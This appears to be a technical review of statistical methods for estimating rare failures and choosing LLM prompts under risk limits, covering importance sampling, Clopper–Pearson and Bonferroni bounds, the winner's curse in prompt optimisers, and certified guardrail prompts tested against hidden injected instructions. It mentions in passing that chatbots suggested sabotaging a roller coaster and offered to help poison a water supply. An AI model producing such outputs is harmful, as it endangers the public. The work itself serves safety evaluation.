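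Importance sampling gives a good estimate only if the evaluator samples heavily from the kinds of requests that cause failures. Suppose the assistant also failed on 1 in 10,000 ordinary requests. These failures would be ten times as common overall as those about the two drugs, but there would be a 95% chance that none appeared in the test's other 500 requests. If none did, the 3/n rule would only bound the failure rate on ordinary requests at 0.6%. Importance sampling can therefore measure a known weakness with few requests, but it doesn't tighten the bound on other failures.

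In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) gave an early formal account of the problem, which they call low probability estimation. They used very small models with one to four layers and asked how often a random input would make a chosen token the model's most probable next token. The inputs were artificial, such as random strings of Python code. They ran more than 4 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, which ranged from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000. They then allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 model calls.

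Importance sampling gave the best estimates. The main alternative, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find any input that causes the rare output. One version splits the model's internal state on each input into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. With 65,000 inputs, this gives over 4 billion artificial states to check. This version was more accurate than random sampling. Wu and Hilton still consider this kind of method promising because some failures may be too hard to find by searching. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work with a method that samples the internal states themselves.

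Newer methods deal with whole answers and larger models. Kim and colleagues start with random versions of a maths problem, see which names and numbers appear in the failures, and make those more common in the next round. In the best case, this reduced the number of model runs needed by a factor of 156. It also distinguished models that ordinary tests would treat as equal, such as two with failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061% on one problem. But the researchers left out pairs of models and problems with too few failures to measure, where a deployer would most need help. A maths problem with a few blanks to fill is also much easier to search than the full range of customer requests.

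Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to a model's outputs for a single query. They alter the model's internal activations to make it more likely to give harmful answers, generate answers from this unsafe version, and weight each one by how much less likely it is under the original model. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000, and they generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute-force sampling. The method requires access to the model's weights, so a deployer who rents a model through an online service can't use it.

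They also used the method to study how rewording a request changes the risk. For one harmful request, the original wording had an estimated 1-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer from the open model Phi-4, while the riskiest of 25 rewordings had a 19% chance. This is a selected example, and the lower figure was too small to check by brute force, but rewording also shifted the estimates for many other requests by a factor of 10 or more.

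*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that samples from the original model, so it needs no unsafe version. The method pauses at intervals and shifts the remaining budget to the unfinished answers that look most likely to end in failure.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for models that deployers can reach only through an online service. The method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. The researchers run 1,000 prompts, keep the worst 10%, and generate similar prompts that do at least as badly. They repeat this until enough outputs cross the chosen threshold. If 33.5% cross it after three selections, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. They got this result for answers of at least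 20,000 tokens from Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, using 3,700 runs. A random sample of that size would have contained about one such answer.

These prompts were strings of tokens picked by a formula, not requests from real users. When Eshra and colleagues changed the small model that supplied the tokens, their estimate for one open model, Nemotron Nano 9B, fell from 54.5% to 0.9%. They therefore describe their results as controlled comparisons, not forecasts of how often failures will happen in use.

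## Choosing a prompt under a stated risk limit

Upper confidence bounds can also help a deployer choose between candidate prompts. Prompt Risk Control, the procedure behind Zollo and colleagues' chatbot example, uses these bounds to reject prompts that may be too risky.

### The steps

The deployer starts with a list of candidate prompts and two numbers. The limit, α, is the highest risk the deployer will accept, such as a dangerous dose in 0.5% of outputs. The failure probability, δ, is the highest acceptable chance that the test will pass a prompt whose true risk is above α. A δ of 0.05 corresponds to 95% confidence.

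The evaluator then runs every candidate on the same sample of queries, gives each output a loss, and computes an upper confidence bound on each candidate's risk. The evaluator keeps the candidates whose bounds are no higher than α and picks one of them by another measure, such as average helpfulness.

Suppose the online pharmacy tests its two prompts on 2,000 queries with a limit of 0.5%, and the dangerous doses turn up exactly as often as expected.

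| Prompt | Dangerous doses | Observed rate | Upper bound | Mean loss | Survives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 2% | 2.7% | 0.067 | no |
| B | 2 | 0.1% | 0.36% | 0.101 | yes |

A has the better average, but the pharmacy deploys B because A breaks the limit.

These are Clopper–Pearson bounds, which are exact for counts of failures. If k of n queries fail, the bound is the failure rate p at which the chance of seeing k or fewer failures equals δ:

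P(k or fewer failures in n queries, at rate p) = δ

The table uses a δ of 0.025 for each prompt, so that both bounds hold together with at least 95% confidence.

The evaluator can choose the final prompt using the same test outputs as the screening. Choosing and certifying a prompt on the same data is normally a mistake, but Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learn then Test* that this guarantee covers all the prompts that pass the screening at once, so it holds whichever one the evaluator picks. The guarantee covers only the risk, so the chosen prompt's score may still overstate its helpfulness.

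### The cost of comparing many prompts

With a δ of 0.05, a bound may be too low in up to 5% of tests. If an evaluator computed 20 bounds from separate samples, the chance that at least one was too low could reach 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing δ by the number of candidate prompts. Each of the 20 bounds then has at most a 0.25% chance of being too low, so the chance that any is too low is at most 20 × 0.25%, or 5%. This works even when all the candidates are tested on the same queries.

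The correction makes every bound higher. The table shows Clopper–Pearson bounds for a prompt tested on 500 queries.

| Number of candidates | Bound with no failures | Bound with five failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60% | 2.1% |
| 20 | 1.19% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 1.96% | 4.0% |

The bounds grow slowly with the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, the evaluator can get back to a bound of 0.60% by doubling the clean queries per candidate to 1,000, which means scoring 20,000 outputs in total.

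The correction also leads the evaluator to reject more good prompts. With a limit of 2% and 500 queries, a prompt tested alone passes with up to four failures, but a prompt tested as one of 20 candidates passes with at most one. A prompt with a true failure rate of 0.5%, a quarter of the limit, would pass 89% of the time if tested alone but only 29% of the time as one of 20. With 2,000 queries, it would almost always pass, even as one of 20.

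Angelopoulos and colleagues describe an alternative called fixed-sequence testing. The evaluator ranks the candidates before looking at the test data, perhaps using a small pilot, then tests them in that order, each at the full δ. The evaluator stops at the first candidate that fails and keeps all the earlier ones. If the first candidate fails, none is kept, however good the second one is.

In their experiments, this rejected far fewer good candidates than Bonferroni did. But they mainly tuned numerical settings, such as the score above which an image classifier reports an object. Such settings often have a natural order from cautious to permissive, which prompts lack.

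### Bounding an average loss

Clopper–Pearson works only if each output is scored as pass or fail. For losses anywhere between 0 and 1, Angelopoulos and colleagues test the hypothesis that each candidate prompt's mean loss is above α. They keep a prompt if its test results would be very unlikely under that hypothesis.

The simplest way to bound a mean loss is Hoeffding's inequality:

Upper bound = observed mean + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

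With 500 queries and a δ of 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality adds 0.055 to the mean loss, or 0.077 if the evaluator corrects for 20 candidates. The addition is the same whatever the losses are, so even a prompt with 500 losses of zero gets a bound of 0.055. The Hoeffding–Bentkus method takes into account that losses can't vary much when their mean is close to zero. For 500 losses of zero, it gives a bound of 0.006, the same as Clopper–Pearson.

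Zollo and colleagues compared the two methods on a code-writing test using CodeLlama-7B. They drew 500 programming tasks at random, used them to compute both bounds for one system prompt, checked the bounds against the remaining tasks, and repeated this 100 times. The Hoeffding–Bentkus bound was closer to the observed error rate. A task counted as a failure only if all ten of the model's attempts failed, so the bound would be of little use to a user who gets a single attempt.

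### Bounding the tail

*Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) bounds VaR and CVaR by bounding the whole distribution of losses. The evaluator sorts the test losses from lowest to highest. For each test loss, a statistical test gives the minimum share of all future outputs that should have a loss no higher than it. These minimums all hold at once with probability 1 − δ. The evaluator then assumes that any output with a loss between two test losses has the higher one, and that any output with a loss above the highest test loss has the worst loss possible.

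The resulting curve gives an upper bound on the loss at every quantile. Its height at 95% bounds the 95% VaR, and its average over the last 5% bounds the 95% CVaR. Because one curve gives all these bounds, the evaluator can switch to another risk measure after the test without a further correction.

The bound on tail risk depends heavily on the statistical test. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test lowers the observed share of outputs at or below each loss by the same amount, about 5.5 percentage points for 500 outputs. The evaluator must then allow for 5.5% of future outputs having a loss of 1, so the bound on the 95% CVaR is always 1. The Berk–Jones test makes smaller corrections at the ends of the distribution, where these shares vary less from sample to sample.

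On an image-recognition task, Snell and colleagues got a CVaR bound of 0.971 with Kolmogorov–Smirnov and 0.419 with a version of Berk–Jones adapted to the tail. The CVaR they measured with the second method was 0.207, so even the better bound was about twice the measured value. Their best bound on the mean was much tighter, at 0.055 against a measured 0.048.

Some of this looseness is unavoidable without further assumptions about the losses. If all 500 test losses are zero, up to 0.6% of future outputs could still have a loss of 1. The 95% CVaR would then be 0.006 / 0.05 = 0.12, so no valid bound at 95% confidence can be lower. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 candidates, the lowest valid bound is 0.24. A deployer who wanted a CVaR below 0.2 would have to reject all 20 prompts even if none had produced a bad output.

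Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, confirm that the older methods are very cautious. They tuned image and text classifiers on 200 examples and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. With Berk–Jones bounds, the risk stayed within the limit every time, so the classifiers gave up more usefulness than the limit required. With the method from *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, which is accurate only for large samples, the risk stayed within the limit in only 84% of repeats, too few for the method to count as valid.

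Shi and colleagues' own method did so in 90% to 96% of repeats and came much closer to the limit. They assume that losses fall steadily as one setting increases, which lets them search many values of that setting without correcting for multiple comparisons. Candidate prompts have no such setting, so an evaluator who used these bounds to compare prompts would still need a Bonferroni correction.

For a limit on VaR alone, the evaluator can count the outputs above the threshold and use Clopper–Pearson to bound the true proportion. In the chatbot example, at most 7.5% of outputs may have a toxicity score above 0.05. With 3,500 queries and 20 candidates, a prompt would pass if no more than about 6.3% of its sampled outputs scored above 0.05.

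### The chatbot and the medical summaries

Zollo and colleagues applied this limit to 20 system prompts for Flan-T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model. They used 3,500 queries from an Anthropic dataset of conversations, scored toxicity with the program Detoxify, and scored helpfulness with a separate model. The most helpful prompt overall exceeded the limit on new queries, but the most helpful of the prompts that passed the risk check stayed within it.

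Both prompts begin with "You are a helpful chatbot". The one with the highest average helpfulness score includes instructions to "provide accurate information, share wisdom, and be friendly", while the one that met the risk limit includes instructions to focus on "spreading positivity, sharing knowledge, and being kind". It would be hard to guess from the wording which was safer. When a user asked how to sabotage a roller coaster, the model suggested a method with the first prompt and refused with the second. This is one selected example, but it shows the kind of output that the average helpfulness score did not reveal.

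The limit is still permissive, since it allows 75,000 outputs in every million to score above 0.05, however toxic they are.

In another experiment, Zollo and colleagues used Falcon 40B to summarise patients' questions for doctors. They scored each summary by its word overlap with one written by a person, and required the losses to have a Gini coefficient of at most 0.33. With 500 test questions, the prompt they chose under this limit gave more equal losses than the prompt with the best average score. The losses were measured per question, so this doesn't show that the summaries served different groups of patients equally well.

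All these models date from 2022 or 2023. The statistics apply to any model, but the size of the trade-off between helpfulness and toxicity varies between models, and newer ones may behave very differently.

### Correcting for a change in queries

The bounds assume that the test queries are random draws from the queries the system will face. Zollo and colleagues offer a correction for when the mix of queries changes and the deployer has new queries but no scores for them. The correction assumes that each query has the same distribution of losses before and after the change.

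Suppose a pharmacy has 10,000 test queries from the summer, and 5% of them are about flu. In winter, 50% of its queries are about flu. The evaluator keeps all 500 flu questions and a random 1 in 19 of the other 9,500, which leaves 1,000 queries in the winter proportions. The evaluator can compute the bounds as before, but with a tenth of the data.

In practice, the evaluator has to estimate how much more or less common each query has become. Zollo and colleagues train a classifier to tell old queries from new ones and use it to derive a weight for each query, with an uncertainty interval. If the widest interval is ε, they lower every share on the loss curve by ε / (1 − ε). With an ε of 0.05, each share drops by 5.3 percentage points, which makes a bound on the 95% VaR useless.

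They tested the correction by moving from ordinary conversations to queries people had written to provoke harmful answers. They used about 40,000 scored queries from ordinary conversations and 39,000 unscored provocative queries to bound the median toxicity for a single prompt.

| | Median toxicity |
|---|---|
| Bound without the correction | 0.00078 |
| Bound with the correction | 0.01541 |
| Measured on the new queries | 0.00083 |

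The uncorrected bound was slightly too low. The corrected one held, but it was 19 times the measured value. Its confidence level was only 90%, because the weights and the loss curve each had a 5% chance of error. A bound on the median also doesn't limit the toxicity of the more toxic half of the outputs, which is what a deployer would worry about with hostile queries.

### Later uses

*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent application. A guardrail is a filter that blocks harmful messages before they reach a system or its users. The paper's guardrail is a general-purpose model with a system prompt specifying what to block. The risk is the share of attacks it misses, and the usefulness is the share of harmless messages it lets through.

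They generated 20 candidate prompts, computed Clopper–Pearson bounds with a Bonferroni correction at 90% confidence, and chose the most useful prompt whose bound was within the risk limit. The table shows how the chosen prompts performed on new messages from BIPIA, a test with malicious instructions hidden in documents.

| Limit on missed attacks | GPT-4o mini: missed | GPT-4o mini: harmless allowed | GPT-5.4 mini: missed | GPT-5.4 mini: harmless allowed |
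|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 84% | no survivor | no survivor |
| 20% | 12% | 86% | no survivor | no survivor |
| 30% | 25% | 88% | 17% | 86% |

GEPA, an automatic prompt-writing method, optimised a prompt for average performance with GPT-4o mini. That prompt missed 33% of attacks and allowed 90% of harmless messages. Under the 10% limit, the guardrail missed far fewer attacks but blocked an extra 6% of harmless messages.

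Two models, two datasets and three risk limits gave 12 settings. In four of them, no prompt passed the screening. In the other eight, every prompt that passed stayed within its limit on new data. These limits are much looser than most deployers would want for dangerous outputs, and stricter limits would need much more data.

Jawad and colleagues also prove a weak guarantee about usefulness. With 20 candidates and 500 harmless messages, it ensures with 95% confidence only that the chosen prompt is within 16 percentage points of the most useful surviving candidate.

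The same statistics can be used to select settings other than prompts. *I-CALM* (2026) uses them to set how uncertain a model may be before it should decline to answer. It computes a bound for each of 101 thresholds and takes the most permissive one that keeps errors within a limit.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee applies to the whole population of queries and not to each user, as Zollo and colleagues stress. A prompt could still pass a 3% limit if 20 of the pharmacy's 1,000 customers always got dangerous advice.

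A δ of 0.05 does not mean that a surviving prompt has a 95% chance of being safe. Suppose all 20 candidates are above the limit. Most tests will reject all of them, but up to 5% will let at least one through, and every survivor will be unsafe. A pass is therefore less reassuring when the deployer has little reason to think any candidate is good.

The test also has to match the live system. The chatbot experiment used greedy decoding, so its result wouldn't apply to a product that samples at a temperature of 1. Zollo and colleagues require that the temperature be the same in the test and in deployment, and that the provider not change the model without notice. *Taming Variability* (2025), which applies related methods to language models, lists changes in queries and prompts over time as open problems.

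Errors in the scores carry over into the guarantee. Detoxify scores only the reply, for traits such as insults, threats and obscenity. In an example from Zollo and colleagues, a user asks how to poison a water supply and the chatbot politely offers to help. A low toxicity score for that reply would be correct, but a deployer who relied on it would miss the danger. False alarms can also cause a good prompt to be rejected. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of good outputs, a flawless prompt would almost always fail a 500-query test with a 1% limit.

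One remedy is to base the guarantee on human ratings. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* describes a system that generates answers until one has an automatic score below a cutoff. People rate a sample of answers in advance, and the evaluator sets the cutoff so that the CVaR of the human ratings stays within the limit. The guarantee holds even with a poor automatic scorer, but the system then has to generate more answers before one passes. The experiments used a second scoring program in place of human raters, so they don't show how well the method works when people and automatic scorers really disagree.

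### When no prompt survives

Prompt Risk Control can reject every candidate. This may mean that all the prompts are too risky, or that the test was too small to show that any is safe. The observed failure rates help distinguish these cases. If the best prompt has no failures in 500 queries but the upper bound on its failure rate is 1.19%, a larger test may certify it for a limit of 1%. If it fails on 3% of queries, more data won't help, and the deployer needs better prompts or a better model.

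A better prompt may not exist. When Zollo and colleagues used Llama 2 7B to summarise news articles, the average losses were already between 0.80 and 0.85 out of a maximum of 1, and the bounds, especially those on the tail, were too close to 1 to be informative. Zollo and colleagues suggest that an organisation in this position should improve the model before deploying it. The organisation could also train the model to avoid the worst outputs, as Liu and colleagues do.

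The deployer could instead raise the limit. With Bonferroni bounds, this is statistically valid even after the deployer has seen the results, because the bounds hold for all the candidates simultaneously, whatever the limit is. But a deployer who keeps raising the limit until a prompt passes is no longer using it to decide how much risk is acceptable. It's safer to agree on the limit before the test and to require a separate reason for changing it.

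### A limit or a weighted sum?

Instead of setting a limit, a deployer could add the mean and the tail and pick the prompt with the lowest total. Suppose the pharmacy uses the mean loss plus 0.2 times the 95% CVaR, and considers a third prompt, C. C leads to dangerous doses as often as A, in 2% of outputs, but its ordinary answers are better, with a loss of 0.01. For simplicity, the table uses the true values instead of bounds.

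| Prompt | Mean | 95% CVaR | Mean + 0.2 × CVaR | CVaR within a limit of 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.067 | 0.39 | 0.145 | no |
| B | 0.101 | 0.12 | 0.124 | yes |
| C | 0.028 | 0.37 | 0.101 | no |

Prompt C has the highest weighted sum because its better ordinary answers outweigh its dangerous dose recommendations, which are 20 times as frequent as B's. Only B meets the risk limit, and no improvement in C's ordinary answers would make C acceptable under it.

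The weighted sum is reasonable if the losses reflect the true harms and the pharmacy is willing to trade dangerous doses against convenience. A limit suits a deployer who isn't willing to make that trade, or who can't say how many clumsy answers are as bad as one dangerous dose. A weighted sum also picks a winner even when every candidate is unacceptable.

Limits have their own drawbacks. A prompt with a CVaR of 0.201 fails while one with 0.199 passes, even if the first is much more useful. Below the limit, extra safety doesn't affect the choice, so a prompt with a CVaR of 0.19 is chosen over one with 0.02 if it is even slightly more helpful. The choice can also depend heavily on the limit. If the pharmacy allowed a CVaR of 0.4, all three prompts would pass and C would be chosen for its higher mean.

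The pharmacy could combine the two approaches by first rejecting every prompt whose bound is above the limit, then using the weighted sum to choose among the rest. The guarantee would still hold, and a much safer prompt could score higher than one that was only slightly more helpful.

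## Selection errors when many prompts are compared

A risk limit controls how often an unsafe prompt passes a test, but it doesn't make the chosen prompt's other scores accurate. When an evaluator tests many prompts and picks the one with the highest score, that score usually overstates how good the prompt is, because it probably reflects luck as well as quality. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

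### How large the error is

Suppose an evaluator tests 36 prompts on 1,000 questions each. All of them have a true accuracy of 80%, and their scores vary independently. Each score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.26 percentage points. The highest score will on average be too high by:

κ_N × standard error

Here κ_N is the average maximum of N random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.03 for four prompts, 1.77 for 16 and 2.12 for 36. The winning prompt's expected score is therefore about 82.7%, 2.7 points above its true score.

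Testing more prompts increases the error slowly. With 1,000 prompts, the winner's score would be about 4 points too high. Using fewer questions increases the error more. With 36 prompts and only 100 questions, it would be about 8 points.

Real prompts differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for how much. If the prompts' true accuracies have a standard deviation of s and the measurement error has a standard deviation of e, then:

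Real share of the winner's lead over the average prompt = s² / (s² + e²)

If s and e are both 1.26 points, the best of 36 prompts will score about 3.8 points above the average, and half of that lead will be real. With 100 questions, e rises to 4 points and only 9% of the lead is real. It is still sensible to pick the top-scoring prompt because it is probably better than the average prompt, but its lead is a poor estimate of how much better.

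### Shared questions and fresh questions

The example treats the 36 scores as independent, but evaluators usually give every prompt the same questions, so most of the variation in difficulty cancels out. The remaining error depends on how often two prompts disagree, meaning that one answers a question correctly and the other doesn't. Two independent prompts with 80% accuracy would disagree on 32% of questions. If similar prompts disagree on only 8%, the winner's expected lead over an equally good existing prompt falls from 2.7 points to 1.3.

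Testing the winner on new questions removes the rest of the bias, because luck in the first test does not affect the second. Running the winner and the existing prompt on 1,000 new questions takes 2,000 runs, far fewer than the 36,000 in the first test. The new comparison still has a standard error of about 0.9 points. It also works only once, because if the winner does poorly and the evaluator then tries the runner-up on the same questions, they become part of the selection.

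An evaluator without enough questions for a second test can split the first one. They pick the best prompt on one half, score it on the other half, and average the results over many random splits. Marchenko and Somov used this method to check whether automatic prompt-writing programs had overlooked better candidates. Over 12 runs, the best candidate on the test data seemed 2.1 points better than the one the program had returned. With the split halves, the difference was −0.1 points.

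Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, tuned prompts for 11 open models on maths and law questions. The winning prompt's score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points too high compared with a reference value, depending on the subject and the tuning method. Using that score to judge whether tuning beat the default prompt led to the wrong conclusion in 67 of 176 comparisons. Their own method, SIREN, which uses repeated splits, was wrong in nine.

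These figures overstate the winner's curse for a deployer who will use only the best prompt. The reference value is the accuracy of a rule that chooses among the shortlisted prompts almost at random. Given two prompts with 40% and 30% accuracy, it would choose the first 52.5% of the time and the second 47.5%. Much of the gap exists because the winner really is more accurate than such a mixture. Zhang and colleagues also picked winners on one half of the questions and scored them on the other half. The average was only 0.7 to 0.9 points below the winner's score on the full set, and this difference is a better estimate of the bias.

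### What prompt optimisers report

Prompt optimisers are programs that propose, score and rewrite prompts. GEPA has a language model read about a prompt's failures and rewrite the prompt. It returns the version that scores highest on a validation set, a set of questions it reuses throughout the search. MIPROv2 proposes a pool of instructions, then uses a statistical search to find one with a high validation score. Both usually aim for the best average score, so a rare severe failure has little effect on which prompt they choose.

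Optimisers can try dozens of versions of a prompt on a small validation set, which makes the winner's curse severe. Hu and Tang ran GEPA five times on each of three tasks with the small model Qwen3.5-4B, then scored the resulting prompts on 600 questions that the optimiser hadn't used. The table shows the gains over the original prompt when the optimiser used 16 validation questions.

| Task | Gain on the validation set | Gain on unused questions |
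|---|---|---|
| TREC (sorting questions by type) | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| Banking77 (sorting bank customers' requests) | 18.8 points | 1.2 points |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 6.2 points | −0.9 points |

With 16 questions, each is worth 6.25 points, so the apparent gain on GSM8K is one extra right answer. With 256 validation questions, the two measures of the gain differed by at most 3 points.

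A small validation set doesn't always lead to a worse prompt. With the same total budget, GEPA's real gains were about as large with 16 questions as with 256, because the smaller set left enough budget for ten times as many rewrites. MIPROv2 chose from much the same pool of prompts in both cases, and it did better with the larger set. Its real gain on TREC was 11.4 points with 256 questions and 5.8 with 16.

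Errors can also build up over a series of rewrites. Suppose a rewrite makes a prompt 5 points worse, and the measured difference has a standard error of 5 points. The rewrite will still look better 16% of the time, and in those cases the average apparent gain will be 2.6 points. An optimiser that keeps every apparent improvement could therefore report steady progress while its prompt gets worse.

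In practice, this decline was hard to find. Hu and Tang had small models rewrite their own instructions for up to 20 rounds, and most rewrites after the first were harmful. With 16 questions, the final scores were 13 to 20 points too high. The prompts still gained about 14 points on TREC, and their 0.6-point loss on Banking77 was within the margin of error. One possible reason is that a lucky prompt is hard to replace when the optimiser reuses the same questions, since any later rewrite has to beat its inflated score. This blocks harmful rewrites along with some good ones.

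Even a small test on fresh questions corrects most of the error. Scoring the original and current prompts on 64 unused questions removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. Measuring a gain of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

### The best prompt for the worst group

Some deployers want to improve the system for the group of users it serves worst, so they look for the prompt with the highest worst-group accuracy. Marchenko and Somov point out that the resulting gain depends on two selections, the best of many prompts and the worst of several groups:

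Reported gain = max over prompts (lowest group accuracy) − lowest group accuracy with the original prompt

The tests of this measure used three tasks and the open model Gemma 3 12B. In CivilComments, the model judges whether a comment is toxic, and comments are grouped by which of eight identities they mention. In MultiNLI, it judges whether one sentence contradicts another, across ten genres of text. The third task is toxicity classification in six languages. The prompts came from optimisers such as GEPA and from one-line edits that made the original prompt stricter or more lenient. Accuracy here means the average of the accuracies on the two labels.

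To measure the effect of luck alone, they drew 4,000 random resamples of the test examples and recalculated every prompt's gain in each one. They subtracted each prompt's actual gain from its recalculated gain, leaving only noise, and recorded the largest difference in each resample. The average of these differences is the chance baseline, the gain to expect from the top-scoring prompt if no prompt is better than the original.

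| Task | Prompts | Best gain | Chance baseline | Gain that chance exceeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 36 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 5.0 |
| MultiNLI | 33 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Toxicity in six languages | 20 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 4.4 |

On CivilComments, the best of 36 prompts gained 1.9 points, less than the 2.7 expected by chance. The earlier example had the same 2.7 only by coincidence. Here the prompts shared their questions, which reduces the noise, but each group had only about 400 comments, which increases it. The test could have missed a real gain of a few points, but accuracy over all the comments, a much more precise measure, showed no significant gain either. MultiNLI was the only dataset where the best gain was clearly larger than chance would explain.

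Scoring by the worst group adds a lot of noise. Its chance baseline was about three times that of accuracy on the whole test. Each group contains only part of the data, and on CivilComments the lowest-scoring group also changed in more than half of the resamples.

The worst-group score can also understate real gains. One prompt that GEPA wrote raised the Amharic score by 6.1 points, but the worst-language score rose by only 2.4 because German then became the lowest-scoring language. With this prompt, the model caught 85% of toxic Amharic comments, up from 60%, and wrongly flagged 29% of harmless ones, up from 16%. Stricter flagging doesn't fully explain the improvement, because a one-line edit with about the same false-alarm rate caught only 76%. Another GEPA prompt raised the Amharic score slightly less (5.5 points) but the worst-language score more (3.4 points), so the better choice depends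 on whether the deployer wants to help Amharic speakers or raise the minimum across languages.

The number of groups affects how many gains are significant, even when the prompts and answers stay the same. Marchenko and Somov divided the MultiNLI examples into random groups of equal size. With a single group, 17 of the 22 optimised prompts had significant gains, but with ten groups, typically none did. The average size of the effects didn't change, but the confidence intervals widened roughly with the square root of the number of groups. A deployer who divides a test into more groups therefore needs more data to detect the same improvement.

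Even a small length penalty in the selection rule can change which prompt wins. On MultiNLI, rules without one picked a significantly better prompt than the original in 75% of simulated selections on average. Rules with a small penalty for each word beyond 300 never did. The best prompt had 554 words, and its penalty was larger than the score gap between the best and worst prompts in the pool.

### Gains that don't transfer between models

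Four optimised prompts significantly improved accuracy on the group that started out worst. Marchenko and Somov ran them unchanged on two other models, which were about as accurate as Gemma when all three used the original prompt. The table shows the change in that group's accuracy, in percentage points.

| Prompt and group | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o mini | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, Amharic (first run) | +5.5 | −0.2 | −4.2 |
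| GEPA, Amharic (second run) | +6.1 | −3.4 | −2.0 |
| APE, MultiNLI's "verbatim" genre | +3.2 | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| GEPA, MultiNLI's "verbatim" genre | +3.8 | −2.4 | 0.0 |

None of the gains carried over to the other models, and three of the four MultiNLI results there were significant losses. The winner's curse would shrink a gain towards zero in a new test, but it wouldn't turn the gain into a significant loss. Marchenko and Somov conclude that the optimisers had fitted the prompts to Gemma's particular errors. Four prompts are too few to show how common this is, but testing the relevant prompts on a second model cost less than $2.50 per task. A deployer who switches models should rerun the comparison, including the original prompt.

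### Gains and losses across wordings

An optimiser can raise average performance while making the model less reliable on some questions. Faghih and colleagues optimised prompts for five models with GEPA and MIPROv2, then compared each question's accessibility before and after optimisation. Accessibility is the share of a question's wordings that the model answers correctly. The table shows averages over ten optimised prompts per benchmark.

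| Measure | TruthfulQA before | TruthfulQA after | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original wording | 49.0% | 56.7% | 92.2% | 89.6% |
| Mean accessibility | 46.2% | 54.6% | 86.0% | 84.2% |
| Questions right in every wording | 19.2% | 28.3% | 60.0% | 57.0% |
| Questions right in at least one wording | 74.7% | 79.2% | 97.2% | 97.0% |

On TruthfulQA, 40% of questions became more accessible, but 18% became less accessible. A deployer who saw only the 7.7-point rise in accuracy would miss these losses. On GSM8K, 11% became more accessible and 18% became less accessible. In the worst case, a GEPA prompt made 35% of questions less accessible for Gemma 3 4B.

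Noise explains only part of the losses on GSM8K, since rerunning a model with nothing changed made 3% to 6% of questions less accessible. The models already answered 92% of GSM8K questions correctly, so the optimisers could lose far more correct answers than they could gain. Hu and Tang likewise found no real gain from GEPA on GSM8K, where their model started at 95%.

### Keeping a risk limit during a search

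Clopper–Pearson risk bounds with a Bonferroni correction cover a list of candidate prompts that the evaluator fixed before the test. If an optimiser uses the test results to generate new prompts, it may fit them to chance features of the test sample, and dividing δ by the number of prompts tried no longer guarantees that the bounds hold.

Jawad and colleagues offer two solutions for their filter, which has to block harmful messages and let harmless ones through. Their method CPS, which produced the filter results described earlier, separates the search from the test. It runs GEPA on 20 random samples of the training data, fixes the resulting list of 20 prompts, and only then uses separate certification data to compute the bounds. Because GEPA doesn't use the certification data, the amount of searching doesn't affect the guarantee. But if none of the 20 prompts passes, CPS can't use that result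 to write a better one.

CRISP, their other method, continues to rewrite prompts after feedback. In each round, it takes the most useful prompt that has passed and has a language model rewrite it to let through more harmless messages. It also takes the least risky prompt that hasn't passed and has the model rewrite it to block more harmful ones. The examples in these requests come only from the training data. CRISP learns about risk on the certification data through a restricted interface, called Guess-and-Check, which works in three steps:

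1. It computes an upper bound on the prompt's risk from the training data. If this is above the limit, it rejects the prompt without looking at the certification data.
2. Otherwise, it computes a bound from the certification data. If the training bound is higher, and therefore more cautious, it returns the training bound. The search learns only that the check succeeded.
3. If the check fails, it returns a rounded figure based on the certification data and records a failure. After too many failures, the search has to stop.

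The guarantee still holds because the interface can return so few different answers that one can count every possible history of answers. Suppose there have been 40 checks, two of which failed, and each failure returned one of 21 rounded values. The two failures can be placed in 780 ways and their values combined in 21² ways, which gives about 344,000 possible histories. With the training data and the rewriter's random choices fixed, each history leads to one next prompt. Correcting for about 344,000 prompts is therefore enough, whatever the search does.

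The bound on the share of harmful messages missed rises slowly as more prompts are compared. With 903 harmful messages, all blocked, the 90% confidence bound is 0.25% for a single prompt and 1.7% for 344,000. The correction CRISP actually uses is stricter, because nobody knows in advance how many checks and failures there will be.

The table shows CRISP's results on new messages from BIPIA, the test used for CPS.

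| Limit on missed attacks | GPT-4o mini: missed | GPT-4o mini: harmless allowed | GPT-5.4 mini: missed | GPT-5.4 mini: harmless allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 58% | 1% | 78% |
| 20% | 11% | 86% | 14% | 85% |
| 30% | 20% | 86% | 18% | 89% |

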